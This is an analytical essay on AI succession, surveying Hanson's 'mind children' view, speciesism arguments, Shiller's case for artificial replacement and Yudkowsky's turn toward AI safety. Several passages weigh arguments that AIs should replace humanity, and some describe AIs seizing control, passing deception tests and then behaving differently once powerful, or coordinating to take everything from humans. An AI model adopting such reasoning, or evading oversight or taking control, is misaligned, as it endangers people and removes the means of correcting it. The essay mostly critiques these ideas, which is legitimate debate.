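### Why David Shapiro changed his mind

Shapiro writes of AI succession, "I used to believe this." He still thinks machines will surpass us at almost everything that matters, because people always want a better version of whatever they have. A family with a robot that cooks will soon want one that can repair the house. But he no longer thinks this means machines will or should replace us, and he gives three reasons.

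Shapiro's first reason is that humans are too self-centred to pay for their own replacement, so "No AI God will get investors." This is his weakest argument. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that openly aim to build superintelligence, expecting to profit rather than be replaced. He admits that we might hand over control by accident, one compromise at a time, but says he isn't convinced.

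His second is that people might use superintelligence to become "hyper-human", with beautiful, healthy bodies they would not want to leave. He calls humanity a "metastable attractor state". A metastable state is like a ball resting in a dip on a hillside, which stays there unless something pushes it hard enough to roll over the edge. Many people would probably choose this future if they could, but a strong enough force could still push humanity out of that state, and a superintelligence could exert a very strong one.

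Shapiro's third reason concerns Faggella, whom he takes to believe that we have a moral duty to create a superior being and then step aside. Shapiro asks, "says who?" He thinks Faggella must see humanity as inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, which makes the theory misanthropic. This is too harsh, because someone can love humanity and still think that greater things are possible, as a teacher might hope that her best student will surpass her.

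But Shapiro is right that even if machines were better than us in every way, it would not follow that they "must take over the cosmos." Most people think they matter more than frogs without concluding that there should be no frogs. He adds that humans already try to protect many weaker species, whereas machines might not care about living things at all. If so, he suggests, humans may be better judges of worthiness than anything that replaces them.

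## Are AI systems humanity's descendants?

Dan Faggella wants an AI to earn the right to succeed us. The economist Robin Hanson, who questioned Moravec's hardware forecast in 1998, sets a lower bar. He develops Moravec's phrase "mind children" into a theory, arguing that future AIs will literally be our descendants and that fighting them for being strange makes no more sense than fighting our own great-grandchildren. Hanson is right that AIs inherit a great deal from us, but that alone gives us little reason to accept being replaced by them.

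### From copied brains to language models

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) appeared in the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*. After nine years in AI research, Hanson had come to think that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, and that it might be easier to upload an existing one by modelling every small part of a brain.

An upload could also make copies of itself. Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer can earn $100,000 a year, but needs only $10,000 to live on and $5,000 to repay the loan for her computer. If she thinks such a life is worth living, she has a reason to make a copy, and the copy has the same reason to make another. The copies compete for work until the wage falls to about $15,000. Ordinary lawyers lose their jobs, but those who own shares in companies that lend to uploads could still get richer. Hanson advised people who didn't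 want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

He was already comparing successors to children, writing that deciding whether to make a copy is much like deciding whether to have a child. He told readers who feared that uploads would seize everything by force that our children could do that too, and could refuse to repay their student loans. He expected peace if uploads lived, worked and traded among ordinary people, and in a footnote he applied a similar argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

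For years Hanson thought such AIs were very far off. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, his book about uploads, he described asking researchers with at least 20 years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, which implies that the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. By August 2023 he said only that AIs were "at least decades" from replacing humans at most tasks.

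The successors Hanson was defending had also changed, from uploads to language models. An upload is easy to see as a particular person's descendant because it has that person's memories and personality. A language model has no such link to one person, so Hanson now had to base descent on culture instead of copying. In 1994 he had doubted that ideas picked up from people other than one's parents could resist Darwinian pressures for long. In 2023 he took nearly the opposite view, writing that cultural evolution "now dominates DNA evolution".

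Hanson also became less reassuring about money. His 1994 essay argued that almost everyone could gain from uploads. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, his April 2023 essay in Quillette, divides the world into AIs, the owners of AIs and of what they need, and everyone else. Almost everyone is in the last group, and he thought a sudden transition could leave most people to starve without enough charity. He suggested buying insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs.

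His advice about freedom stayed the same. He expects AIs' wages to stay near subsistence because AIs are easy to copy, so people would gain little by enslaving them and would risk a revolt.

### The argument

The full argument has five steps:

1. Evolution makes creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones.
2. A descendant is anything that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier thing caused it to, and that tends to cause more things like itself. Passing on DNA is only one way to do this.
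3. Humans now evolve mainly through culture.
4. AIs inherit human culture and will pass it on to the AIs they help to build.
5. Future AIs are therefore our descendants. They are not rivals, because they do not exist yet, and our fear of them is misplaced.

Hanson made the central claim, that AIs will be humanity's descendants, in another essay for Quillette, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He compared banning advanced AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed behind. He argued that before any space people exist, evolution gives us no general reason to favour one kind of descendant and be hostile to another. In *AI Is Like Our Descendants* (2024), he added that humans have long been growing more "artificial" as they learn to design more of their world and themselves.

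Critics replied that Hanson was using "descendant" as a metaphor. In July 2026 he answered in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that the word is a technical term in the general theory of selection. He accepted the odd consequence that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, their movements count as your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share almost nothing with you and soon stop. He considered a computer virus that can change the copies it makes a better descendant, since its lineage might last.

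He therefore needs a way to tell which descendants deserve our help. He favours those that inherit more from us, need our support most, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will probably do very well by these criteria.

### A granddaughter, a student, a novel and a language model

Suppose a novelist who teaches writing has a granddaughter, a former student and a novel in print, and a company has trained a language model on her books.

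| | What it inherits from her | Can it reproduce? | Does it need her or other people? | Rank by Hanson's criteria | Rank by ordinary attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granddaughter | About a quarter of her DNA, family habits, some values | Yes, with a partner | Yes, through childhood | 2 | 1 |
| Student | Methods, tastes, some beliefs | Yes, by teaching others | For a few years | 3 | 2 |
| Novel | Her style and some of her ideas | Only if people print it or imitate it | Always | 4 | 3 |
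| Language model | Traces of her writing, and much of the culture she shares with others | With human help now, perhaps alone later | Yes, for now | 1, if it can one day build its own successors | 4 |

Hanson does not rank these four or weight his criteria. The model comes first only if the ability to spread counts for a lot. It scores poorly on inheritance from her in particular. If she has published a million words and the company trained the model on ten trillion, her words make up one ten-millionth of the text.

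Hanson could reply that the grandmother learned most of what she values from other people, including her language, her jokes and her idea of a promise, and that the model has learned from them too. But so has her granddaughter, who also has her DNA. The model's only clear advantage is therefore that it might carry this inheritance further.

Two of the criteria also conflict. A novel depends on people more than anything else in the table does, which should count in its favour, but that dependence also means it can't spread without them.

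Ordinary attachment works differently. The novelist loves her granddaughter because she has held her, worried about her and watched her grow up, and would love her no less if the granddaughter never had children. A reader commenting on the 2026 essay made a similar point, that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, but rarely about descendants simply because they are descendants.

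Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants people to choose carefully between AI-dominated futures, wrote a critical reply to the August 2023 essay. Calling AIs "descendants" doesn't help people make that choice if the word applies to every AI. Hanson's 2026 criteria are an improvement because an AI can fail them. An AI that killed our grandchildren would do badly on the criterion of harm to other descendants, so Hanson's theory is a reason to find out whether an AI would do that before anyone builds it.

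### Is it a mistake to resist?

Hanson calls hostility to our artificial descendants a "huge evolutionary mistake". *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), from a blog about cultural evolution, replies that he confuses different kinds of inheritance. A person carries several lineages that reproduce separately, including DNA, ideas and gut bacteria, and what helps one can harm another. Someone who spends her thirties writing books instead of raising children may spread her ideas at the expense of her genes. Similarly, human culture might flourish in machines while human DNA disappeared. People who resist this are siding with one lineage against another, and nothing in the theory of selection makes that a mistake.

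Hanson answers that encoding ourselves in DNA "was a temporary choice; it wasn't going to last forever". He may be right, but his forecast is not a reason to care about one lineage over another.

Most people are not trying to do what natural selection favours. A woman who adopts a child from a distant country does little to spread her own genes, but few people would say she has made a mistake. Concluding from natural selection that people ought to love software as they love their children would repeat the naturalistic fallacy.

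Hanson's partial reply is that our fear of outsiders also comes from evolution, and few moral thinkers recommend acting on it without reflection. Anyone who rejects evolution as a guide should therefore be suspicious of that fear too. This is a good answer to someone whose only objection is an instinctive aversion to artificial minds, but someone who doesn't want machines to kill her family has a reason unrelated to prejudice.

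The claim that AIs are not rivals because they don't exist yet is weaker. A town can worry about floods from a dam before anyone builds it. People alive when advanced AIs arrive may compete with them for land and energy, so AIs could be both descendants and rivals. Hanson allows that people on Earth might reasonably take their own side once there are people in space. If the same holds for AI, people can reasonably be wary of AIs only once they exist, when it may be too late to act.

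### Children don't usually kill their parents

Generations have always disagreed about values, but the young seldom wipe out the old. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* joked that humans have mostly differed over relatively trivial things, such as which god to believe in and which enemies they may kill. An AI that wanted to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware would be a much bigger change.

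Hanson replies that we are too confident about our human descendants. His April 2023 blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that culture changes about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. At fifty times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much change as 1,000 years do now. A woman who is 40 at the start of those 20 years would end them among people who were more powerful than she was and whose values were as foreign to her as those of the eleventh century. Hanson asks readers how sure they are that such people would treat older generations better than AIs would.

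Hanson's other reply is that he expects the legal and social pressures that restrain people to restrain AIs too. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings, but they don't, and he thinks kindness is not the main reason. Laws and social disapproval deter most people, and anyone who joined one such massacre would have to fear being a victim of the next.

This works for retired people because workers expect to grow old, and many have parents they love. AIs would not expect to become human. They could also agree to take everything from humans without threatening one another, since the line between the two groups would be unusually clear. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, which is why he wants AIs to be part of ordinary society. That would probably help, but it might be difficult with minds that think much faster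 than we do and have little need for our company.

### What does a model inherit from human text?

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. To predict well, the model has to pick up grammar, facts, and the ways people argue with, comfort and deceive one another, and this is a real form of inheritance. Hanson lists awe, laughter, love, friendship, law and democracy among the things people are passing on to AIs.

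But people have also written a lot of fraud, contempt and war propaganda, and a model learns to predict that too. Companies then train it further to bring out the behaviour they want. Hanson accepts that an AI's values are roughly those that its makers and customers choose, so what AIs inherit from people depends heavily on a few companies and what they can sell.

A system can also know about a value without having it, just as a historian can write a convincing speech for a Nazi without being a Nazi. Hanson doesn't make this distinction because he defines "genes" as whatever parts of us code for behaviour, so a machine that behaved lovingly but felt nothing would still have inherited love. He responds that, in practice, companies will design AIs to fit human roles and test them for deception, as employers do with people. But as with Faggella's tests, a system could pass and then behave differently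 once it had power.

Even if the first AIs cared about the right things, their successors might not. Hanson expects AIs to pass our culture on when they build better AIs, but his 1994 essay gives a strong reason to doubt it. In it, he predicted that even exact copies of human minds would lose many human values, because the copies that earned the most could buy the most copies of themselves. He expected competition to eliminate "frills" that did not pay for themselves, and to work against even the desire to have children. If competition can strip values from copied people, friendship and democracy will survive among AIs only as long as they are profitable.

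Hanson seems willing to accept this. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents an exchange in which a woman called Katja worries about AIs that only want to make a profit, and Hanson answers that people already want to make a profit. But people usually want profit for the sake of something else, such as a house or their children's education. Hanson's most confident prediction in the exchange is that our descendants "will be adaptive to their circumstances". In his interview on The Trajectory, he similarly says that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that something more adaptive will probably replace the present world order. Bacteria are extremely adaptive, so judging a successor by its adaptiveness leaves out most of what Faggella wants from one.

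Joe Carlsmith, who told Faggella that the successor should be a wiser civilisation, thinks Hanson argues too little for the claim that AI values won't be alien. But he finds one of Hanson's points important and uncomfortable. If human values would drift so far, even without AI, that our descendants built a world we would consider worthless, then anyone who opposes AI succession because of AI's values should be just as worried about those descendants.

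Consistency may well require this, but someone can worry about both. With AI, people can also decide whether to create the descendants, and wait until they know more about what those descendants would want.

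## Is it speciesist to prefer that humans survive?

Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist, a word from the animal rights movement. It isn't speciesist to want the people alive today to survive, because they have an interest in living and we can respect it without discounting anyone else's. It is harder to say whether we may also prefer that later generations be human, if machines could have better lives.

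### Where the word comes from

Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, thought of the word "speciesism" in the bath, according to The Vegan Society's *Animal-Beings/Animal-Things*. In 1970 he circulated a leaflet with that title around Oxford. The philosopher Peter Singer took the word from him and made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975).

Singer's central principle in *All Animals Are Equal* (Singer, 1986) is the equal consideration of interests, which means that similar interests deserve the same weight, whoever has them. He argues that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Kicking a stone along the road does it no harm, but a mouse would suffer if it were kicked. A speciesist lets the interests of his own species override "the greater interests of members of other species", much as a racist favors the interests of his own race.

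Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment. Singer thinks it would be meaningless to give pigs the right to vote because they can't vote. A conscious AI might similarly need protection from deletion but have no use for a pension.

Singer also argues that greater intelligence does not entitle one person to exploit another, and so does not entitle humans to exploit animals. By the same principle, a superintelligence would have no right to push us aside just because it was more intelligent.

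### The extra step

A successionist can build on Singer's principle like this:

1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight only because of its species or substrate.
2. Some future AIs will have interests.
3. It will therefore be wrong to give their interests less weight only because they are not human.
4. AIs could have much better lives than humans, using the same resources.
5. We should bring about the future that contains the best lives, even if this means creating some beings instead of others.
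6. We should therefore let AIs replace us.

The first three steps apply Singer's principle to machines. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize defends similar premises in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He thinks future AIs will quite probably have moral status, and that being made of silicon or built with deep learning is no reason to discriminate against them. He argues that anyone who wants to treat AIs as property should identify a specific ethical reason.

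But the conclusion depends on the fifth step, which is not about species and could also support replacing humans with happier humans. A landlord who must consider applicants equally, whatever their race, is still not allowed to evict a tenant because another family would enjoy the flat more. Moreover, equal consideration applies only to beings that have interests, and an AI that nobody has built has no interest in being built.

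Singer is willing to take the extra step because he is a utilitarian and wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it. Singer (2015) wrote in *The Most Good You Can Do* that our replacement by other conscious, intelligent life is "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". He thought that if machines killed everyone alive, the loss would be a very small part of what would be lost if all intelligent life from Earth died out. He judged the outcome by whether the AI would promote the well-being of all sentient beings. *Two arguments against human-friendly AI* similarly asks whether we might be morally obliged to build an impartial AI instead of one friendly only to humans, while accepting that an impartial AI might threaten our existence.

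In *Speciesism and Painism* (Ryder, 2023), Ryder writes that a given amount of pain matters as much in a robot as in a human. But he also argues that we cannot add up pains or pleasures across individuals, because nobody experiences the total. On his view, the combined pleasure of a trillion blissful machines would not be a reason to get rid of humans.

Ryder's theory doesn't give a strong reason to object to human extinction either. He thinks a painless death matters because it causes pain to relatives and friends, but if everyone died painlessly at the same moment, nobody would be left to grieve. To explain why that would be terrible, one has to say that death itself can harm a person by taking away a life she wanted to go on living.

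### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) is the most careful argument for replacement. He starts by assuming that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally important way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to avoid giving them our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

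He then adds the moral principle that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would give later generations much better lives, even if doing so changes who exists.

The last clause is there because of the nonidentity problem. Suppose a government must decide whether to burn its coal or leave it in the ground. The decision affects where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or two it will have changed who is born. If the government burns the coal, people in 2200 will live in a hotter, poorer world. But none of them would have been better off if the coal had stayed in the ground, because they would never have existed. Most people still think it would be wrong to burn the coal for a small benefit to people alive today. If they are right, we must care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

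Shiller argues that if we should not make the future much worse for a small gain, we should also make it much better for a small sacrifice. When a decision determines who will exist, there is no particular person to harm or benefit, only a choice between higher and lower levels of well-being. He also points out that nearly every important policy will have some bad effects in the distant future, so we could hardly justify doing anything if good effects counted for nothing. This second point shows that benefits must have some weight, but they could still matter less than harms.

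The rest of the argument is about resources. The land, energy and effort that support human lives could support artificial lives that were much better. Once we can create such beings, Shiller concludes, we should engineer our own extinction and let them have the resources.

He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He would not stop anyone from having biological children, and he leaves open whether replacing ourselves is a duty or only the "good and decent thing" to do. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, partly to end suffering in the wild.

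Shiller considers the objection that we could improve humans instead. He replies that it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. He answers people who value humanity for the sake of diversity by saying that artificial minds could be much more varied than ours, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. But he concedes a lot by allowing for those communities, because humanity would not be extinct if they survived.

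Shiller's second assumption also looks weaker than it did in 2017. He imagined people designing artificial characters trait by trait. Companies now train AI systems on human writing, which reflects human vices, and researchers still can't reliably choose what a system will value.

Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, rejecting one of its assumptions because the conclusion seems absurd. This response can be reasonable, but it has sometimes been wrong. In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights by arguing that it would also give rights to dogs and horses. Singer retells the story and sees nothing absurd in extending the basic principle of equality to animals.

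### An island with a hundred people

Shiller's argument requires an impersonal view of population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people. On an impersonal view, one future can be better than another even if it is better for nobody in particular. He doesn't commit to any version of this view, but the simplest compares futures by adding up everyone's well-being.

Suppose an island has 100 inhabitants, who can each expect another 40 units of well-being. The island can support a next generation of either 100 humans, whose lives would be worth 80 units each, or 200 AIs, whose lives would be worth 100 units each. If the islanders agreed to have no children, each would lose 5 units from missing having them. If someone killed the islanders, the island could support 240 AIs.

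| What happens | People alive now | Next generation | Total | Loss to people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have children | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 100 × 80 = 8,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| They choose AI successors | 100 × 35 = 3,500 | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | 23,500 | 500 |
| Someone kills them | 0 | 240 × 100 = 24,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 |

Someone who cares only about total well-being should prefer the massacre. Shiller avoids this conclusion because he rules out force and applies his principle only if we would sacrifice little. Those limits come from giving special weight to people who already exist, not from adding up well-being.

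Some philosophers think that only harms to particular people count. On this view, the massacre is the worst outcome and having children is the best, but having children is better only because the islanders would miss them. If they didn't want children, nobody would lose anything when the last of them died, so the view implies that nothing would be wrong with the end of humanity. Another problem is that, in the coal example, it implies that the government does no wrong to the people of 2200. Shiller calls the idea that we owe little to future generations an extreme view with few adherents.

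A third view counts future lives but also gives existing people rights that no total benefit can outweigh. It forbids the massacre and lets the islanders choose between the other two outcomes. Since billions of people want children and grandchildren, humanity would be very unlikely to choose Shiller's proposal soon.

### May people simply be on humanity's side?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that loyalty to humanity needed no outside justification. Singer quotes the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's claim that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, argued that the universe has no point of view, that humans matter to humans, and that someone's being human can be a good enough reason to help them. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that things would go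 better without us, and thought the question for us would then be "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer might answer this question differently than we would. In *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, an interview on Conversations with Tyler, he discusses why he might side with aliens over humans.

Williams's critics think he makes loyalty to humans too easy to justify. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that someone can deny that humans are more important without claiming to speak for the universe, since a human can make that judgement too. They also raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable, since racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against several objections from Singer and Julian Savulescu, including that he underestimates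 how much speciesism resembles racism and ignores that species membership is arbitrary. Savulescu had earlier argued that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life, a principle that Shiller extends to artificial children.

The comparison with racism is a serious problem for anyone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake. If someone wanted everyone in the future to belong to his own race, most of us would call that wish racist, even if he didn't discount the interests of anyone alive. A successionist can ask why wanting everyone in the future to be human is any better.

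One answer is that wanting your own group to continue is different from wanting no one else to exist. A small people whose language is dying can want grandchildren who speak it without thinking less of anyone else. Similarly, someone can want humans to exist in a thousand years and also welcome conscious machines. This argument justifies wanting humanity to survive, but not keeping everything for ourselves or mistreating the machines we create.

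In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own relatives. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She could accept very gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She distinguishes chimps evolving into humans from chimps breeding llamas that become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over.

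Panickssery also says that biology "hardwired" this preference in her, which is a weaker defence. A commenter replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Love of family, wherever it came from, is easier to defend by what it does for people. Children need adults who care about them in particular, and most of us would not want to live without such bonds.

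People are also attached to projects they expect others to carry on. A scientist may spend decades on a disease she won't live to see cured, and the work would seem much less worthwhile if everyone were about to die. But it is less clear that whoever carries it on must be human. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. A mathematician might be happy for an AI to finish her proof, but someone raising a family probably wouldn't want an AI to take over.

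### Scott Alexander's two futures

The blogger Scott Alexander at first thought that Page and Musk had irreconcilable values, but then found that he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Alexander, 2024), he describes a hopeful future in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art and remember us fondly, while humans stay on Earth or die out peacefully. In the other future, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

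Alexander would want a successor to be conscious, to consist of many distinct individuals, and to care about things like art and philosophy, but none of these is guaranteed. Any AI might study physics because physics is useful, but people may have music only because of accidents in how the human brain developed. He also doubts that humans will avoid the problem by merging with AI, since people haven't merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Now the grandmaster adds nothing, and Alexander expects that the human part of a cyborg will eventually add nothing either.

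Even a successor that met all these conditions would leave him uneasy. He asks us to imagine a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth. He bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He doesn't think this preference is speciesist, any more than it would be racist for Native Americans to want English colonists not to wipe them out. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property override the question of who is superior, and aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

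This is a good answer to anyone who would let AIs kill us because they are better than us, but not to Shiller, who would let people die naturally and never threaten them. To test Shiller's view, the aliens would have to arrive peacefully, offer to look after us and ask us to stop having children. Many people would still refuse, but they would need to appeal to something other than a right not to be killed, such as the loyalty that Williams defends or a right to have a family.

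Alexander concludes that the AIs he would trust with the future won't appear by default. He thinks the work needed to create a good successor is the same work needed before we could trust it to decide what happens to humanity.

### Mundane Mandy and Galaxy-brain Gavin

In a comment on Panickssery's essay, Cleo Nardo named the two sides. "Mundane Mandy" wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies. "Galaxy-brain Gavin" is impartial, thinks about the very distant future and doesn't care what substrate a mind runs on. Like Forethought, Nardo suggested dividing up space. Mandy would get everything within 1 billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest, out to 45 billion.

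Volume grows with the cube of distance, so Mandy would get roughly one part in 91,000. If Gavin could reach only 10 billion light years, as another commenter thought, her share would be one part in a thousand. Either would be far more than she could use. But someone pointed out in reply that Mandy doesn't want to risk everything she cares about to give Gavin a small chance at his utopia, and a fair division is worth little to her if she doesn't survive to receive it.

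A LessWrong post from August 2025, *A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin*, argues that Gavin should side with Mandy for his own reasons. It relies on the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Life has been adapting for billions of years, whereas an AI that destroyed us might have improved itself for only a short time and might then stagnate or perish.

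The post illustrates this with "Ants 2.0", which are as intelligent as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, leave trails to food or look after their young. If they replaced all ordinary ants, they would soon die out, leaving no ants at all. The author suspects that a superintelligence could lack something equally important, such as the right balance between stability and change. An AI could get stuck for ever if it was too cautious about modifying itself, or fall apart if it was too eager.

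A reader asked why the AIs couldn't take control but keep humans around in case the AIs needed help getting out of a rut. The author replied that if the rut came from the AIs' own values, the AIs might not want to get out of it, so humans could help only if they were still in charge.

The ant example shows that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee survival, but the ants fail because the author has removed their instincts. We don't know whether a superintelligence would have a similar gap, and unlike a pigeon, it could study the beings it was about to replace. Humanity's long record is also less reassuring now that we have nuclear weapons. The argument still gives Gavin a good reason to wait, because extinction is permanent and he can change his mind later. But if an AI civilisation proved durable, he would have to abandon Mandy, and she would have no reason to change her mind.

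### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Mandy and Gavin disagree about both facts and values. To separate the two, suppose that AIs turn out to be conscious, happy, kind and able to survive for a billion years. Alexander would lose many of his worries, and the argument from Ants 2.0 would fail. Panickssery would still want her descendants to exist, and Williams would still ask which side we were on. Panickssery and Williams disagree with Shiller about values, so no discovery about machines could settle their disagreement.

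If AIs feel nothing, Shiller's argument fails, because there would be no better lives to make room for. Singer would also have no interests to weigh on the machines' side. Page's reported complaint would fail too if it depended on the value of conscious machines. Robin Hanson could still call the machines our descendants, but few people would want to leave them the world.

Shiller warns his critics not to rely entirely on doubts about machine consciousness, because better science could remove those doubts and leave the moral question unanswered. Similarly, a successionist who is sure that AIs will be conscious still has to explain why we should create them in our place rather than alongside us.

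Which beings matter is partly a question of values. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen took seriously the arguments that seem to make human extinction desirable, but he thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival. He also argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If he is right, even a perfect test for consciousness would not identify which machines have interests that we could wrongly discount.

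## Why do AI safety researchers reject an unchosen successor?

Many AI safety researchers would accept non-human minds running the future one day, but they object to an unchosen successor, an AI that takes control before anyone knows what it values. They expect such an AI to care about little or nothing worthwhile, and they doubt that anyone could regain control from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to spread this argument, at first believed nearly the opposite.

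### What the young Yudkowsky wanted

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalls reading the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's prediction that history would reach a point beyond which humans could no longer understand the world. He first thought "Yes, he's right," and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, aged 17, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites* (1996), his announcement to a mailing list, he said the essay included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

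Two years later Yudkowsky argued about this with Nick Bostrom, who doubted that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind could know what was right without being motivated to do it. He wanted designers to give these machines strong moral drives, and make sure they were kind to humans and let us upload our minds. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that making sure of this "would be immoral", and as bad as torturing children to death. He thought people should program an AI to look for the correct answers to moral questions, whatever those turned out to be.

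One of Yudkowsky's reasons, a sensible one, was that designers who gave an AI fixed values might choose the wrong ones. He imagined a machine with a rigid definition of "human" that kept people alive forever but forbade them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom, and said he would prefer a quick death. Bostrom advised taking as many precautions as time allowed, but Yudkowsky thought delay could only make things worse.

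Yudkowsky was not hoping for human extinction, but he refused to make human survival a condition of creating superintelligence. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors", which allows for people becoming superintelligent themselves. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he listed ways that humans might survive alongside superintelligences. He thought it moderately probable that the machines would leave our universe for a better one and ignore us, and less likely that they would set aside a quintillionth of their computing capacity for the species that had created them.

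### The case he left out

Yudkowsky later reconstructed his reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It went roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, all outcomes are equally good, so it makes no difference what we do.
3. If it does, the problem of finding that meaning is too hard for humans, who have argued about it for 2,500 years. We need a superintelligence to solve it.
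4. So anyone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe us out must think either that wiping us out is right or that nothing is right. In neither case do they have grounds to object.

The second step is correct as arithmetic. If *p* is the probability that nothing matters, and *D* is how much better it would be to build a superintelligence if something does matter, the expected benefit of building one is:

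*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *D*

For any value of *p* short of certainty, building is a good idea if *D* is positive and a bad idea if it is negative. So we can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless, but we still have to find out whether *D* is positive.

Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would do what was right, because he thought of "should" as a force that would compel any mind that understood it. He therefore overlooked the possibility that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity even though doing so was wrong. Bostrom had described almost exactly this possibility in 1998, when he distinguished knowing what is right from wanting to do it.

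Yudkowsky warns that he is working from memory, but the older documents support his account. In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he treated benevolence as something engineers had to design, and asked whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the decisive realisation to late 2002. In December 2004, he told another mailing list that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", or superintelligences (Yudkowsky, 2004).

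A summary of his essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* attributes the change to the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes, whether or not it resembles a person. Evolution, for example, has no desires, yet it produced the eye. It also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, because nothing in the process gives any weight to the caterpillar. If a superintelligence is an extremely powerful optimization process, moral arguments will change what it does only if its design makes it respond to them.

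Some people still prefer the original view. In a discussion titled *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, one reader says that Yudkowsky "simply became irrational, and let emotions guide his logic". But Yudkowsky gave a logical reason for changing his mind, and the third case is a real gap regardless of his feelings. He also concluded more generally that people can't get around their own confusion by handing it to a machine.

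### Why would an unchosen AI have bad aims?

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will". The thesis, which Nick Land rejects, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it will do anything worthwhile. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so safety researchers need a further argument to show that an unchosen successor would probably be bad.

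Yudkowsky gave one reason in "Value is Fragile" (2009). He thinks a good future depends on many separate values, and that losing one of them could ruin it, much as getting one digit of a telephone number wrong means you don't reach your friend at all. For example, a mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and then repeat it for ever. A mind that valued everything we do except consciousness might fill the galaxy with art, science and friendship that nobody experienced.

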